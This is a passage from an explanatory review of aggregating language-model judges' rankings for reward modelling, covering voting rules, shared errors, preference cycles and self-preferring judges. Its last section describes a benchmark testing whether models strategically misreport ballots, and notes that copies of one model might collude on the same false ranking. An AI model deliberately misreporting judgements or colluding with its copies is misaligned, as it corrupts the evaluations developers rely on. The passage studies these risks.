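This can exclude even the Condorcet winner. Consider eight responses, and for simplicity count support by rankings instead of scores:

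- Judge 1: X, B, A, D, C, E, F, G
- Judge 2: X, A, C, B, D, F, E, G
- Judge 3: X, A, B, C, E, D, G, F
- Judge 4: A, B, C, D, E, F, G, X

Three of the four judges rank X first. For every pair among the other seven responses, at least three judges support alphabetical order, so Judge 4's ranking gives a list of seven, from A to G. X can't go at the end of that list because only Judge 4 ranks it below the others. Each of the other rankings reverses two pairs, so it gives a list of at most six, including X. The longest list therefore omits X. Such cases may be rare, and a developer can avoid them by checking for a Condorcet winner first.

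Yu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 4,000 consensus rankings and used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 2,000 safety prompts. The resulting model rejected slightly fewer harmless requests than one trained with Skywork, a conventional reward model, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers in a separate test of writing quality. A consensus of judges can therefore produce a useful reward model, but the experiment doesn't compare this consensus rule with Borda or any other rule on the same judgements. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges in the consensus procedure, so the writing test may partly reflect preferences the model learned from it.

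#### One judge against five

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that training with a single judge produced a better model than training with a panel. They trained Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring the answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used the rubric to judge the answers. A rubric earned a higher reward if it led the judge to score a recent answer well above one from earlier in training, on the assumption that later answers are usually better.

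Li and colleagues then replaced the judge with a panel of five small models, including the original, and tried five ways of combining their judgements. RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge using the rubrics can identify the better response. The last column is the trained model's average score on twelve benchmarks.

| Method | Rubrics on RewardBench 2 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 46.0% | 69.3% |
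| Average score | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 66.2% |
| Share of votes, with a penalty for disagreement | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| Average score gap, with a bonus for valid format | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| Average score gap, with bonuses for valid format and agreement | 45.1% | 66.2% |

They suggest that the extra judges probably used different scales, which weakened the training signal. This may explain part of the result, but majority voting ignores the size of each judge's score gap and still led to one of the two weakest models. The method with only a format bonus also averages scores across judges, because the average gap equals the gap between the averages. Yet its rubrics did as well on RewardBench 2 as those from the single judge.

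Another explanation is that the original judge happened to suit this training method. When Li and colleagues used other Qwen3 models as the only judge, the trained model averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%. The 4-billion-parameter judge, which was also on the panel, produced the lowest average. Changing the single judge could lower the average about as much as adding four more judges. Four of the twelve benchmarks, two of them coding tests, also accounted for nearly all the gap between one judge and majority voting.

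The experiment doesn't test which voting rule is best, because each vote was between only two answers. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to simple majority in that case.

Better evaluation results don't always lead to a better trained model. Majority voting produced better rubrics than averaging scores, but the model trained with them performed worse. Skywork scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the rubric methods, yet the model trained with it averaged only 59.7%. Kemeny's small lead in the peer evaluation is therefore weak evidence that it would train a better model.

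A panel may still be useful if the developer plans to change judges later. When OLMo-3-7B, which was not on the panel, was used as the judge, rubrics from the method that penalised disagreement scored 46.2% on a second test, JudgeBench, compared with 40.2% for rubrics from the single judge. But the two methods based on score gaps did worse than the single judge, at 38.0% and 31.1%, so the benefit depended on how the developer combined the judgements.

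### Shared errors

Adding judges improves accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output, so a feature that misleads one judge may mislead them all.

Suppose five judges compare pairs of responses, with one correct response in each pair, and each judge is right 80% of the time. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all five choose the wrong response on 15% of the pairs because of something like its confident tone, and on the rest each judge is independently right about 94% of the time.

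| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 94% | 85% |
| All five agree | 33% | 78% |
| The panel is wrong when all five agree | 0.1% | 19% |

Shared errors make the judges agree much more often, including when they are wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they chose the right response. Adding judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above 85%. A better voting rule doesn't help either, because any rule that respects unanimity will select the wrong response when every judge prefers it.

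If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the share of *n* judges who are wrong varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the second case ρ is about 0.71, so the five judges are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Adding a newer version of a model already on the panel may therefore add little information, while giving that family of models an extra vote.

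The peer evaluation gives a rough idea of how much real judges have in common. On average, the six judges' rankings had a Pearson correlation of 0.21 with the leaderboard. If the judges had differed from the leaderboard independently of each other, averaging their rankings should have raised the correlation to about 0.47, but it reached only 0.30. Some of what they had in common may have been correct, since they could all have noticed when a weaker model gave a better answer. Comparing their rankings with the leaderboard can't distinguish those cases from errors they shared.

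Human checks can find errors that every judge makes. For their benchmark, Yu and colleagues had two people check each consensus ranking and kept only the rankings both accepted. They skipped this step for the training data, where a shared error would affect the reward model directly.

Judges should also vote without seeing one another's verdicts, because otherwise even a diverse panel can end up with shared errors. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that disagreement from other models and pressure to reach a consensus can distort a language model's judgement.

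### Cycles within one judge

A single judge can also produce a Condorcet cycle. Suppose a judge compares responses two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

The judge prefers A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and clarity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. No single score for each response can reproduce all three choices, but three orderings, one per criterion, can.

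Whether a cycle appears depends on what the developer asks the model for. The judge in Li and colleagues' experiment gives each answer one total score, so its scores for a fixed set of answers can't form a cycle. Asking for a complete ranking also prevents cycles. In both cases the criteria still conflict, but the weights or the judge's unstated priorities settle the conflict before the developer sees the result.

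Some apparent cycles in a model's preferences are just inconsistency. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note that language models' votes can change with the order of the options. A developer should therefore repeat each comparison with the two responses swapped before concluding that a model has cyclic preferences.

When the cycle is real, a maximal lottery over the judge's overall preferences would pick each response a third of the time. But this lottery can do badly on a single criterion. On accuracy, it wins only 17% of the time against A, counting a tie as half a win.

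A *Blackwell winner*, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, keeps the criteria separate. The developer sets a target for the win rates on each criterion, and the Blackwell winner is the distribution over responses whose win rates come closest to that target against its most difficult opponent. Suppose the target is to beat every response at least 40% of the time on accuracy and at least 40% of the time on average across the three criteria. Producing A 80% of the time and B 20% just meets both requirements, and no other mixture does. The developer has to decide how much accuracy matters, whereas the overall majority treats the three criteria as equal.

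### Judges that favour their own answers

Gao and colleagues also compared how each model ranked its own answers with how the other five ranked them. On the general questions, all six models ranked themselves higher than their peers did, by between 0.1 and 0.9 places. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while its peers gave it 3.9. In mathematics, however, two of the six ranked themselves lower than their peers did.

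The answers carried no names, so hiding the author doesn't prevent this bias. A model may recognise its own style, or write in the way it considers best.

Combining the rankings greatly reduced the effect. Removing each model's ranking of itself changed its average place under Kemeny by at most about 0.3 on the general questions. Gao and colleagues credit the aggregation method, but having six judges is probably enough to explain most of the reduction. If a model moves itself up by 0.9 places, its average place across six judges changes by only 0.15, so Borda would also dilute the bias. However, removing self-rankings doesn't stop the three versions of GPT-4o, which make up half the panel, from favouring one another.

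In training, the bias matters most when the responses come from different models. If they all come from one model, a judge that favours that model tends to raise all their scores together, which doesn't change their order. Yu and colleagues used responses from several model families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which also supplied three of the four judges in the detailed version. Their three-vote requirement limits the effect of the bias, because one biased judge can't add a pair to the consensus unless two others agree.

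Li and colleagues found a possible sign of self-preference when one model wrote both the answers and the rubrics. Its rubrics scored 46.0% on RewardBench 2, while rubrics from a separate model scored 48.4%. The trained models had the same average, 69.3%, so any bias had no visible effect on overall performance.

### Language models as strategic voters

A judge could also misreport deliberately to change the winner. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether language models can do this. Each of its 600 small elections has five voters and three to five options, and uses plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting or Copeland. (In approval voting, each voter marks any number of options as acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.) The model receives a true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program checks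 every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a false ballot would give the model a better result than a truthful one, and which ballots achieve the best result.

One prompt asks the model for an honest vote, a second asks for the best possible outcome, a third stresses the importance of honesty in collective decisions, and a fourth tells the model to act as an expert in voting theory. In half the elections, the model can't gain by lying, which makes it possible to detect models that misreport for no reason.

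The paper doesn't report how any language model performed, so it can't yet show how often they find a profitable lie. It gives figures for ballots chosen at random, which any strategic model should beat. In the elections where a profitable lie exists, a random ballot improves the outcome for the voter this often:

| Rule | Success rate of a random ballot |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
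| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |
| All five rules | 22.0% |

These figures measure how many of the possible ballots work, but a strategic voter needs to find only one, so the figures don't show that Borda is the hardest rule to manipulate. In the experiments by Holliday and colleagues, Borda was easier to manipulate than instant-runoff voting.

Even if language models do well on the benchmark, a judge used in training may have neither the motive nor the information to manipulate the result. The benchmark provides both by giving the model preferences over the outcome and showing it the other ballots. A developer can withhold the other ballots, but judges that are copies of the same model may still submit the same false ranking without communicating. They would then act as a coalition, so the group manipulation rates Durand measured would be more relevant than the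 power of a single ballot.
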